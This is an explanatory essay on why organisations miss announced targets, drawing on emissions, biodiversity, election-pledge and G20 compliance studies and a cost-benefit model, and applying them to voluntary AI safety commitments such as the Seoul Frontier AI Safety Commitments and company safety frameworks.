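# Why announced targets fail, and what that implies for voluntary AI safety commitments

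## What an announced target is, and which AI promises count as one

An announced target is a public statement that an organisation will reach a stated result or take a stated action, with or without a deadline. Governments announce targets for carbon emissions, hospital waiting times and school attendance. Companies announce them for recycled packaging or the share of women in senior posts, and since 2023 the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have announced them for safety. An announced target is also a voluntary commitment if no law required it when the organisation made it, even if a law later requires the same thing. The companies that agreed safety commitments with the White House in July 2023 intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy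 AI* (2023).

Many public statements about the future do not qualify as targets. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement, includes the sentence "Our ambition is to lay the necessary foundations for safe adoption." This does not specify what would count as success, by when, or which government has to act. Because the same document may contain both firm promises and ones that sound firm but commit nobody to anything, each promise has to be assessed separately.

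### The parts of a target

A climate example shows what a full target contains. Suppose a cement company announces in 2025 that by the end of 2030 it will cut the yearly carbon dioxide emissions from its kilns by 30 percent from the 2020 level of 10 million tonnes. The head of operations is responsible for the result. An outside auditor checks the tonnage every year. If the company misses the target, its executives lose half of that year's bonus. The company may recalculate the 2020 figure only when it buys or sells a plant, and it must then publish the old figure beside the new one.

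This target has nine parts: who promises, the action or result, the measure, the starting point, the deadline, the person responsible, the checker, the consequence of a miss and the rule for changing the target. A small change to any of them can greatly weaken the promise. If the company had promised 30 percent less carbon dioxide *per tonne of cement* and then raised its output by half, it would have hit the target while its total emissions rose by 5 percent (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). The company could exploit the starting point just as easily. If emissions had already fallen to 8 million tonnes by 2025, it had made two-thirds of the promised cut before it announced anything. The auditor and the bonus don't change what the company promised, but they determine whether anyone finds out about a miss and whether the company faces any consequence.

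AI promises rarely have all nine parts. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, "frontier" being the usual word for the most advanced general-purpose models. The easiest of these promises to check is that each organisation would publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, in time for the next summit, in France. The full wording is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online collection of AI laws and policies. Here is how that one promise compares with the cement target:

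| Part | Cement target (invented) | Seoul promise to publish a framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who promises | The company | Sixteen named organisations, each for itself |
| Action or result | Lower kiln emissions | Publish a safety framework focused on severe risks |
| Measure | Tonnes of carbon dioxide a year | Partial: anyone can see whether a framework exists, but there is no standard for how good it must be |
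| Starting point | 10 million tonnes in 2020 | **Missing** |
| Deadline | End of 2030 | The summit in France, due in early 2025 |
| Person responsible | Head of operations | **Missing** |
| Checker | Outside auditor | **Missing** |
| Consequence of a miss | Executives lose half a bonus | **Missing** |
| Rule for changing it | Only when a plant changes hands, with both figures public | Approaches may change if the organisation explains why in public |

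The signatories partly filled some of the gaps. They promised to assign roles and responsibilities inside their organisations, though they named nobody in public. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing whether a company follows its own framework, so a company could keep that promise by saying that outsiders take no part. The rule for changes is also loose, because an organisation can make any change if it gives its reasons.

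The same signatories made another promise that has no date. They agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. This is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. It has a triggering event instead of a deadline. Anyone can tell that a deadline has passed, but only someone with access to the model and its test results can tell that a trigger has occurred. The lack of a checker therefore weakens a pause commitment more than it weakens a promise to publish a document.

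### Five outcomes

The cement company meets its target if its kilns emit 7 million tonnes or less in 2030, and misses it if they emit more. It revises the target if it changes the terms before the deadline, say by moving the date to 2035. The target has disappeared if the company has not reported the result by the end of 2031. Finally, the outcome is impossible to judge if the wording or the public evidence does not let an outsider tell whether the company met the target, as with a promise to "significantly reduce" emissions.

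Real cases do not always fit a single label. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, keeps a public log of changes to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished its latest round of model evaluations three days after the policy's three-month deadline. In the same update it lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic thus missed one deadline and revised the terms for later ones, and the revision does not turn the earlier miss into a success. The log also includes goals that Anthropic reported meeting. In April 2026 it said it had launched a set of planned research projects and completed an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. The evidence in each case is the company's own account, which is more persuasive for an admitted miss than for a success.

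A disappeared target is different from one that is impossible to judge, although in both cases the organisation doesn't tell the reader whether it met the target. If the cement company kept quiet but a national emissions register recorded 8.5 million tonnes from its kilns, outsiders would know that it had missed. They couldn't use a register to check whether a company had kept the promise, among the 2023 White House commitments, to "prioritize" research on the societal risks of AI, because the word specifies no quantity. Such vagueness is common. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies' frameworks, found commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether the companies had kept them.

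### Keeping a promise and achieving its purpose

Compliance means that an organisation did what it promised, while effect means the change that the promise was supposed to bring about. The cement company could comply by selling its dirtiest kiln to a competitor, which would lower its own emissions but not the amount of carbon dioxide entering the atmosphere. The rule about recalculating the 2020 figure whenever a plant is bought or sold is meant to prevent this.

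An organisation can also promise what it was going to do anyway. An action is additional if the organisation would not have taken it without the commitment. When Anthropic agreed in Seoul to publish a safety framework, it had already published one eight months earlier. OpenAI was in a similar position. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), an OpenAI vice president pointed to the Preparedness Framework that the company had adopted the year before. Publishing a framework was therefore not additional for either company, though the Seoul promises about what a framework should contain may still have led them to change something. The 2023 White House commitments include a promise to develop and deploy advanced AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change, which an AI company has commercial reasons to do anyway.

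A company can also miss a commitment's terms and still achieve its purpose. Anthropic wrote of its late evaluations that the extra three days let its teams get better at eliciting what the model could do, and that the results were of higher quality. If so, the delay served the rule's purpose better than meeting the deadline would have. But Anthropic was judging its own lapse, and an organisation can describe almost any miss this way.

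Compliance is much easier to establish than effect. Measuring effect requires estimating what would have happened without the promise, which is unusually hard for safety frameworks because they are meant to prevent rare and severe harms. A year without a catastrophe is consistent with the frameworks working, but also with the risk having been low that year.

### The AI promises in order

**The White House commitments (2023).** In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and eight more companies joined that September (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to share information about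 risks, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images, public reports on what each major new model can and cannot do, research on societal risks, and work on social problems. Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, pointed out at the time that the White House did not explain how anyone would hold the companies to account (*White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023).

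**Company safety frameworks (from September 2023).** In a safety framework, a company makes promises about its own conduct. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, companies promise to test their models for severe risks and to address those risks with information security, limits on how people can use the models, and internal accountability. Many of the promises depend on a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is AI that compresses two years of progress in AI capabilities, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Companies often revise these documents. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4, so judging whether the company kept a promise requires first identifying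 which version was in force.

In May 2024, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea secured the **Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments** from sixteen organisations in North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, including Zhipu.ai of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. More had joined by February 2025. Each organisation agreed to publish a framework, define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, set out what it would do if a model reached that point, and report publicly on how it was carrying out these commitments. Organisations may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

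**The White House accord (September 2026).** On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on a model during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members that oversees the rest. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) found that the parties had announced no means of enforcing it. The accord had no deadlines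 until December, when the six companies agreed on the first ones.

**National AI strategies (from 2017).** A national AI strategy is a government's plan for AI in its own country, usually covering several years and combining research money, training, computing capacity, use in public services and new rules. The government makes the promises, and its own ministries and agencies are responsible for keeping most of them, with companies and universities as partners or recipients of funds. The executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 is similar, though it was more a set of instructions to federal agencies than a strategy. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classes it as addressed mainly to government, and as defunct. A government that sets a ten-year target may leave office long before the deadline, so the target can pass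 to a successor that never promised to meet it.

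## How often announced targets are missed

Organisations meet their announced targets more often than many people assume, but the record varies widely. Most companies with emissions targets for 2020 reported that they had met them, and parties that win elections keep most of their pledges at least in part. But the world's governments fully met none of the twenty biodiversity targets they had set for the decade to 2020. These figures are hard to compare because researchers differ in what they count as success and in how they treat targets that nobody reports on.

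### Corporate emissions targets for 2020

Jiang, Kim and Lu, in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), followed 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions ended in 2020. Together these companies directly emitted 2.5 billion tonnes that year, about 5 percent of the world total. The paper reports that 633 companies (60.8 percent) met their targets, 88 (8.5 percent) failed, and 320 (30.7 percent) had targets that disappeared.

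The data come from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which asks companies every year about their emissions and targets. The sample includes only substantial targets, those that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of the emissions from a company's own operations or from the energy it buys. On average, the companies had promised to cut emissions by about 24 percent.

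The study classified each target by what the company wrote in the last survey that mentioned it. A target counted as met if the company reported 100 percent progress or marked it as achieved. It counted as failed if the company was still reporting on it in 2021, when the survey covered 2020, and had not reached 100 percent. It counted as disappeared if the company's last report on it came earlier and showed less than 100 percent. For example, a company might have announced a 2020 target in 2016, reported progress in 2017 and 2018, and left the target out from 2019 onwards. The study excluded companies that stopped answering CDP altogether, so every company in the disappeared group was still filling in the survey but had stopped mentioning the target.

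Many companies had more than one target. A company that failed any target counted as failed, but a company that met one target and dropped another counted as having met its targets. The 31 percent therefore leaves out some dropped targets.

These findings rely on what companies report about themselves. Companies in the failed group had made significantly smaller emissions cuts through real changes, such as energy efficiency and renewable power, than companies that reported success. This suggests that the labels reflect a difference in performance, although the emissions figures also come from the companies.

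The disappeared group is harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues think it mixes companies that quietly dropped a target they expected to miss with companies that replaced it with a more ambitious one for a later year. On average, these companies had cut emissions about as much as the successful ones, but more of them had been behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15 percent happened in 2020. Counting only the reported failures would give a very flattering picture of the energy industry, where only two companies failed but about 39 percent had targets that disappeared, the highest share of any industry.

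### Calculating the miss rate

How many companies missed their targets depends on how many of the 320 disappeared targets were misses. If *m* is the share of them that were, the miss rate is (88 + 320*m*) / 1,041. Three ways of treating the disappeared targets give very different answers:

| Treatment of the 320 disappeared targets | Calculation | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 88 / 721 | 12% |
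| Assume 63.2 percent of them were misses | (88 + 202) / 1,041 | 28% |
| Count all of them as misses | (88 + 320) / 1,041 | 39% |

Jiang and colleagues identified companies with disappeared targets that had promised to cut their total emissions and were still reporting those emissions to CDP. They compared each company's 2020 emissions with its abandoned target and found that 63.2 percent of these companies had fallen short. The researchers could not check intensity targets, which promise lower emissions per unit of output or revenue, because they did not have the output or revenue figures.

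The 28 percent is therefore an extrapolation, which assumes that companies with intensity targets fell short just as often. That could be wrong in either direction. Growing companies find intensity targets easier to hit than targets for total emissions, as in the cement example. But in 2020 the pandemic cut many companies' output, which made targets for total emissions easier to meet and helped less with intensity targets. The 28 percent is still the most reasonable of the three figures. The 12 percent is the least reasonable, because leaving out the disappeared targets amounts to assuming that they were missed as rarely as targets with a reported result. The disappeared targets that could be checked were missed about five times as often.

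Even if every disappeared target was a miss, the failure rate would be 39 percent, and most companies would still have met their targets. That would be false only if at least 113 of the 633 companies that reported success, or 18 percent, were wrong about it. This is possible because no outsider audited the claims for the study, but nothing in the emissions data points to error on that scale.

The sustainability news site Trellis swapped two of the study's numbers in *The consequences of missing emissions targets?*, reporting that just 88 companies had hit their targets and 633 had failed. Those numbers imply that 8 percent of the companies succeeded, but the real figure was 61 percent.

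### Who noticed the failures, and what they cost

Jiang and colleagues also looked at whether anyone outside the companies learned of the failures. They found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed. Of these reports, 26 acknowledged the miss, 16 of them in plain words such as "failed" or "missed". In the other ten, readers had to compare the target with the result themselves. Twelve companies issued press releases about the outcome of their targets, and all twelve had met them.

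News coverage was just as thin. Journalists reported on 48 of the 633 successes, 3 of the 88 failures and none of the 320 disappearances. All three companies whose failures made the news (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear) had already admitted them in their own reports.

To test whether companies suffered for missing their targets, the authors first looked at share prices. They measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's price movement not explained by the market as a whole, over the three days around each moment when investors could have learned the result: CDP's release of the data to investors in October 2021, the publication of sustainability reports, and news stories. They found no significant reaction.

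They then used a difference-in-differences method to compare how companies that failed and companies that succeeded changed from the years before the results came out to the year after. They looked at environmental proposals from shareholders (for American companies only), the tone of media coverage, and environmental scores from two rating agencies. Again they found no significant penalty overall. They considered four innocent explanations: that investors had reacted to earlier progress reports, that people forgave companies for missing ambitious targets, that people made allowances for the pandemic, and that emissions hardly matter in some industries. None of these explained the result. They did find one penalty, a lower score from the rating agency MSCI for companies that had missed *unambitious* targets. With only 88 failures in the sample, they could have missed small penalties.

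Hardly anyone knew about the failures, so the absence of a penalty does not prove that investors are indifferent. Kraft Heinz's and FedEx's missed targets did make headlines, and in the days around those stories their shares fell by 5.8 and 4.2 percent relative to the market. Both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two companies are weak evidence, and many other things can move a share price in two weeks. But if the pattern is real, companies that admit a miss are the most likely to be penalized for it.

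After companies announced their 2020 targets, by contrast, media sentiment and both agencies' environmental scores improved significantly, although share prices did not react. More companies also got news coverage for setting a target (89) than for the result (51).

Surprisingly, the study found that 34 percent of companies in countries that required environmental disclosure had targets that disappeared, compared with 22 percent elsewhere. The success rate was also lower in those countries, at 57 percent against 71 percent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under closer scrutiny may prefer dropping a target to reporting a miss. Or companies in countries without such laws may be less careful about what they report as a success, in which case the 71 percent is too high.

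The comparison cannot show that disclosure laws cause targets to disappear, because the countries differ in many other ways. In countries with a freer press, for example, fewer targets failed and fewer disappeared. But a company can comply with an environmental disclosure law and still say nothing about an old target, unless the law specifically requires reporting on targets. The same could happen in AI, because a rule that requires a company to publish a safety framework does not require it to report whether it kept each promise in the framework.

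### Biodiversity targets, election pledges and summit commitments

The record on biodiversity is the worst of those considered here. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, an international treaty, adopted twenty goals called the Aichi targets, nearly all due by 2020. According to the convention's *Global Biodiversity Outlook 5* (2020), the world fully achieved none of the targets and partially achieved six.

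The twenty targets contain 60 elements, and a target counted as achieved only if all of its elements were. It counted as partially achieved if at least one was. The target on protected areas, for instance, was only partially achieved. The world was likely to conserve the required 17 percent of land and 10 percent of coastal and marine areas, but it had made more modest progress on making those areas well managed, connected to one another and representative of different ecosystems, which the target also required.

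A rule like this makes full success unlikely even when each part goes fairly well. If a target has three parts and each has an independent 80 percent chance of success, the chance of achieving all three is only 51 percent (0.8³). But the rule does not fully explain the Aichi result, because the world achieved only seven of the 60 individual elements, or 12 percent. It made progress on another 38 and made none or moved backwards on 13. The Convention's secretariat could not assess the remaining two.

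Election pledges have a better record than their reputation suggests. In 31 of 33 countries in an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their election promises. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) examined over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries and found that parties that went on to govern at least partly fulfilled a clear majority of theirs. An earlier version covering 54 campaigns (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) put the share at 59 percent, or 5,044 of 8,547 pledges.

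Parties that govern alone fulfill the largest share of their pledges. British governing parties, which all had their own parliamentary majorities, at least partly fulfilled 86 percent of their pledges, and Sweden's single-party minority governments fulfilled 87 percent. Researchers from the Polimeter, a project that tracks Canadian election promises, wrote in Policy Options (2025) that Justin Trudeau's first government made 353 promises. It kept 236 of them (two-thirds) in full, partly kept another 92, and broke 7 percent.

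Researchers at the University of Toronto score the promises that leaders make at summits of the G7 and the G20, two groups of large economies. *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) assessed 13 of the 174 commitments from the 2024 summit. Each member received +1 for full compliance with a commitment, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or doing the opposite. The average score *S* was +0.40. The researchers convert this to a percentage as 50 × (*S* + 1), which gives 70 percent, close to the 71 percent average that the G20 Research Group reports for the G20 overall.

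The 70 percent average includes partial credit, so G20 members kept a smaller share of their promises than it suggests. Of the 272 individual scores behind the average, 135 (50 percent) were for full compliance, 112 (41 percent) for partial compliance or work in progress, and 25 (9 percent) for failure. If every member had started work on every commitment and finished none, the summit would still have scored 50 percent.

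The table sets the different records side by side.

| Promises | Kept in full | Kept at least partly | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,041 companies' emissions targets for 2020 | 61% | Not counted | The companies |
| 20 Aichi biodiversity targets | 0% | 30% | The treaty's secretariat |
| Governing parties' election pledges, 12 countries | No common figure | 59% | Academics |
| Trudeau government's pledges, 2015–2019 | 67% | 93% | Academics |
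| 13 commitments from the 2024 G20 summit | 50% | 91% | University researchers |

### Why the rates differ

Some promises are easier to keep than others. In the study by Thomson and colleagues, about 9 percent of the governing parties' pledges were to leave something as it was. Parties at least partly kept 89 percent of these, compared with 56 percent of pledges to change something. Organisations can therefore raise their compliance rate by making easy promises. The G20 commitment with the highest score, 93 percent, was that members "support" reliable and diversified supply chains for the energy transition, which a government can do in many ways.

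However, difficulty does not fully explain why targets are missed. Among the companies that Jiang and colleagues studied, those with more ambitious emissions targets were no more likely to miss them. One reason may be that companies choose their own targets, and a company that expects large cuts to be easy is more willing to promise them.

Control over the result matters at least as much. A party that governs alone does not have to bargain over its programme, and a majority coalition's odds of fulfilling a pledge were about a third of a single-party majority government's. Within coalitions, the prime minister's party was more likely to fulfil its pledges than its partners were. In Canada, the federal government finds it harder to keep promises about health care and child care because it needs the provinces to act and cannot force them to.

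The biodiversity record shows the same pattern. By 2020, 170 countries, or 85 percent of the treaty's members, had updated their national biodiversity strategies, which a government can do by itself. Indicators of policies and actions were overwhelmingly positive, but most indicators of the state of nature got significantly worse. An AI company can likewise keep a promise to publish a safety framework without anyone's help. Keeping a model's risks below a threshold is harder, because it also depends on what the model turns out to be capable of and how people use it. Even if companies kept most of their promises to publish documents, that would therefore be weak evidence that they will keep their promises about risk.

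A promise can also be kept without having made a difference. In Germany, 45 percent of the pledges made by parties that ended up in *opposition* were at least partly fulfilled. Thomson and colleagues give two likely reasons: a governing party had made a similar pledge, or the policy was so uncontroversial that any government would have adopted it. Some of the pledges that governing parties keep must also be for policies that would have been adopted without a pledge.

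The rate also depends on who judges. On average, countries reported to the Convention on Biological Diversity that they were on track to meet or exceed 37 percent of their own national biodiversity targets, while the convention's secretariat found that the world had met none of the global Aichi targets. Much of that gap arose because countries had set themselves different or easier goals, and only 23 percent of the national targets matched the Aichi targets well. Lenient self-assessment may also explain some of it.

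Independent judges first have to decide which promises to score. Thomson and colleagues counted a statement as a pledge only if evidence could later show whether it had been fulfilled, which excluded a promise of "fair treatment for all." Their 59 percent fulfilment rate therefore covers only testable promises. When seven researchers independently judged whether 40 pledges had been fulfilled, any two of them agreed 93 percent of the time on average. Agreement on what counted as a pledge was lower, at 74 percent in a test on a Canadian party's manifesto. The White House promise to "prioritize" research on societal risks would probably not have qualified as a pledge, and researchers who score AI companies have to decide how to treat such promises.

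The Toronto researchers also choose only G20 commitments that they can measure and that members can at least partly carry out within a year, so their 70 percent figure is weak evidence about the other 161 commitments from the same summit.

Whether a record looks good or poor can depend on how partial success is counted. During its last term, from 2021 to 2025, the Trudeau government kept 44 percent of its 354 promises in full and 32 percent in part. Its combined total of 76 percent beat the average of 70 percent for Canadian governments since 1993, but the share it kept in full was well below the average of 56 percent. Partial success also means more for some promises than for others. If a government promises to cut a tax rate by five percentage points and cuts it by two, taxpayers still gain something. If an AI company promises not to release a model until certain safeguards are in place,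 and then releases it with half of them, the missing safeguards may be the ones that mattered.

Finally, the miss rate depends heavily on when promises are scored. Université Laval (2026), whose researchers run the Polimeter, published a count about a year after Mark Carney's Liberals won the 2025 election. The government had fulfilled 9 percent of its 440 promises in whole or in part and broken 3 percent. Another 26 percent were under way, and 62 percent were still pending. The 88 percent under way or pending can't be counted as missed, since the government still had years to act. By contrast, Trudeau's second government called an election after less than two years and ended with 48 percent of its promises broken, which the Polimeter researchers blame more on the short term than on the pandemic.

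Corporate emissions targets for 2030 are at a similar halfway stage. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) summarises a study of large American companies by The Conference Board, a business research group. Among S&P 500 companies with targets for emissions from their own operations, 58 percent reported that these emissions had stayed flat or risen between 2021 and 2025. These companies have not missed their targets yet, and some may have planned to make most of their cuts late in the decade. But there is reason to expect a worse result than in 2020, because Jiang and colleagues found that companies that set targets more recently tended to have poorer environmental records than those that set them earlier.

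## Why organisations announce targets they may not meet

Companies that announced emissions targets for 2020 gained better press and better environmental ratings, and Jiang and colleagues found no general penalty for those that missed their targets. A company in that position can therefore benefit from announcing a target whether or not it meets it. A simple model with four quantities shows when this happens and what would have to change for the company to keep its promise.

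### A model of the decision

*A* is the reward for announcing a target, which might be good publicity, easier recruitment or a friendlier regulator. *C* is the cost of meeting the target, excluding what the organisation would have spent anyway. *p* is the chance that people notice a miss and attribute it to the organisation, and *L* is what the organisation loses if they do.

Once it has made the promise, the organisation can either deliver at a cost of *C* or not deliver and accept an expected loss of *p* × *L*. It will choose the smaller amount, so it will deliver when *C* is less than *p* × *L*. Announcing the target is worthwhile when *A* is larger than the smaller of the two amounts.

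In an invented example, a company would gain $10 million from announcing a target, have to spend $40 million to meet it, and lose $200 million if people noticed a miss. Suppose first that *p*, the chance that people notice a miss, is 0.03, which is close to the share of failed emissions targets that made the news (3 of 88). The expected loss from a miss is then only $6 million, so the company won't spend $40 million to avoid it. It will still announce the target, with no intention of meeting it, because it expects to gain $4 million overall.

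Now suppose that after the announcement an auditor starts publishing the company's results, and *p* rises to 0.5. The expected loss from a miss rises to 100. Delivering for 40 is now cheaper, so the company delivers, even though it did not intend to when it made the promise.

But if the company had known that *p* would be 0.5, it would not have promised anything, because it would have given up 40 for a reward of 10. The table also includes a case in between.

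| *p* | Expected loss from a miss | A company that has already promised | A company that has not promised yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6 | Misses | Announces, for a gain of 4 |
| 0.10 | 20 | Misses | Stays silent, since announcing would lose it 10 |
| 0.50 | 100 | Delivers | Stays silent, since announcing would lose it 30 |

With these numbers, empty promises stop being worthwhile once *p* passes 0.05, and delivering becomes worthwhile once *p* passes 0.2. Better monitoring therefore makes organisations keep costly promises they have already made, but it also discourages them from making new ones. A company that expects close scrutiny will make a promise only if the reward exceeds the cost of delivering. It can meet that condition by finding a bigger reward or by choosing a promise that costs less to keep.

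### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the company knows what delivery will cost. Suppose instead that it has only an estimate, 5, and that *p* is 0.03. Delivering looks slightly cheaper than the expected loss of 6, so the company announces the target and intends to meet it. If the cost turns out to be 40, it will give up, under the model. An outsider can't distinguish this from the empty promise, so a miss alone is poor evidence that an organisation was insincere.

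The model also treats the organisation as a single decision-maker, although the benefits and burdens of a target often fall on different people. A chief executive who announces a ten-year target gets the publicity at once and may have retired before anyone has to fund the work or explain a miss. This makes empty promises more attractive than they are in the model.

Staff who care about the promise, however, press the organisation to keep it. Some may have joined because of it, and they may argue for a budget, then resign or talk to journalists if they don't get one. A public promise also strengthens their case inside the organisation, because a manager asking for resources can cite it. This pressure doesn't depend on outsiders noticing anything, so a promise with a low *p* is not necessarily empty.

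Psychologists have tested whether going public makes people try harder, and their results conflict. In *When Intentions Go Public*, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2009) studied intentions tied to an identity people wanted, such as a law student's plan to read law journals regularly. People did less to carry out such an intention if someone else had noticed it. The researchers' explanation is that recognition made people feel as if they were already the person they wanted to become. But in a meta-analysis of goal-setting studies, Epton and colleagues (2017) found that goals changed behaviour more when people set them publicly.

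The meta-analysis covers far more kinds of goals, but its studies of public goals may have differed from the others in many ways besides publicity. Gollwitzer and colleagues varied publicity experimentally, so their evidence about cause is stronger, but it applies only to goals tied to identity. Both findings could be right if the effect of publicity depends on whether the audience will check later. An audience that only notices the goal provides the reward immediately, like *A*, while one that will ask about progress raises *p*.

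Neither result transfers easily to organisations. A company has no self-image that praise could satisfy, and the person who announces its target is usually not the one who has to meet it. The experiments apply more readily to individuals within a company, such as a founder who feels that setting up a safety team has largely dealt with safety. To show that publicity changes what companies do, researchers would have to compare announced targets with similar private ones, which are hard to find.

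### Promising what was already planned

*C* is zero when an organisation promises to do something it was going to do anyway. Any reward then makes the announcement worthwhile, and the organisation will almost certainly keep its word.

England's Public Health Responsibility Deal, which ran from 2011 to 2015, shows how a voluntary scheme can fill up with promises that take little effort to keep. Food and alcohol companies, public bodies and charities signed pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. In *Getting England to be more physically active*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) examined four of the physical activity pledges. They reviewed the evidence on whether the promised measures work, and used the signatories' published plans and progress reports to assess whether the Deal had led them to do anything they would not have done otherwise. An evaluation needs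 both steps, because an employer that reports a new cycling scheme may have budgeted for it before signing, and the scheme may not make anyone healthier.

A wider evaluation, *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, traced the weakness of the pledges to the people who chose them. In 2013, 16 of the 21 members of the group that steered the Deal represented major industries. Alcohol companies and their trade associations held 11 of the 15 seats in the alcohol network, including the chair. Partners generally preferred giving consumers information and education to measures more likely to change what people bought and consumed. Companies could have restricted their own marketing, for example, which the evaluators considered effective for both food and alcohol. But a leaflet about sensible drinking costs a brewer much less than a fall in beer sales. The evaluators concluded that most of the pledges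 signatories chose were likely to have little effect on health.

Measuring from an earlier year can also make a promise easier to keep, as in the cement example. In May 2010 a group of American food manufacturers formally agreed to sell a trillion fewer calories in 2012 than in 2007, according to *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*, a review of such schemes. Any fall in calories sold between 2007 and the agreement counted towards the target. The pledge may still have had an effect, but a fair test would compare calorie sales after 2010 with the trend before it.

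Promises that are easy to keep also distort the evidence on international treaties. By the 1990s some scholars had observed that states comply with most treaties even though violators are rarely punished. They concluded that violations mostly come from unclear wording, a lack of capacity or unexpected events, and that help and discussion work better than penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but objected to the conclusion, because states choose which treaties to sign and rarely negotiate one they expect countries to keep breaking.

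They compared this to a school board member who counts mistakes at concerts to find out whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She hears equally few at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra with 75 percent fewer rehearsals may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, so her count is informative only if she also considers how hard the music is.

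For treaties, the equivalent of difficulty is what Downs and colleagues call depth, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Their paper illustrates the relationship between depth and punishment with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 percent and could both gain by cutting them. In any one period, each country does better still by keeping its own tariffs high while the other cuts. The only deterrent is that the other country will then raise its tariffs again for a while. A threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. Larger cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions.

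The historical evidence fits fairly well. SALT II, an arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent, and its limits closely matched what both sides had been planning to build. Countries made most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals associated with the Montreal Protocol before they ratified it. As trade agreements became much more demanding, states also strengthened enforcement. The World Trade Organization, unlike its predecessor, authorises retaliation automatically unless its members unanimously object.

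Countries that cut emissions before ratifying the Montreal Protocol, however, may have been preparing to comply with it, in which case the treaty did cause some of the early cuts. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that three arms agreements from around the end of the Cold War required deep cuts without enforcement provisions. They respond that the Soviet system was collapsing, so some of those cuts might have happened anyway. They may be right, but their argument relies heavily on estimates of what would have happened without the treaty. The more modest claim that a high compliance rate cannot show that penalties are unnecessary does not depend on those estimates.

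### Promising in order to head off regulation

A promise can also be worth making because it reduces the chance of a law. Suppose a proposed law would cost the company in the earlier example 300, and a voluntary promise would make it 20 percentage points less likely to pass. That reduction in risk is worth 60 to the company, so the reward for announcing rises from 10 to 70.

The company now gains by making the promise even under close scrutiny. With *p* at 0.5, it announces the target, spends 40 to meet it and comes out 30 ahead. With *p* at 0.03, it does better by announcing the target and missing it, for a gain of 64. The threat of a law gives companies a reason to make expensive promises, but they also need a reason to keep them. Lawmakers could provide one by reviving the law after a company misses its target, but only if they find out about the miss.

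Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) developed this idea more fully in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, people who want stricter rules have to spend time and money on organising and lobbying, so companies can improve their conduct just enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile. The improvement is smaller than the law would have required, but both sides can still be better off because they avoid paying for a political fight.

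The researchers tested the model on releases of toxic chemicals in American states, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases where the threat grew. This is evidence that pre-emption can produce real action, although conservation groups may also influence companies in other ways, such as through customers and employees. American law required factories to report these releases publicly, so a company could not easily have satisfied its critics with an announcement alone. An AI company's promise about its internal research is much harder to check.

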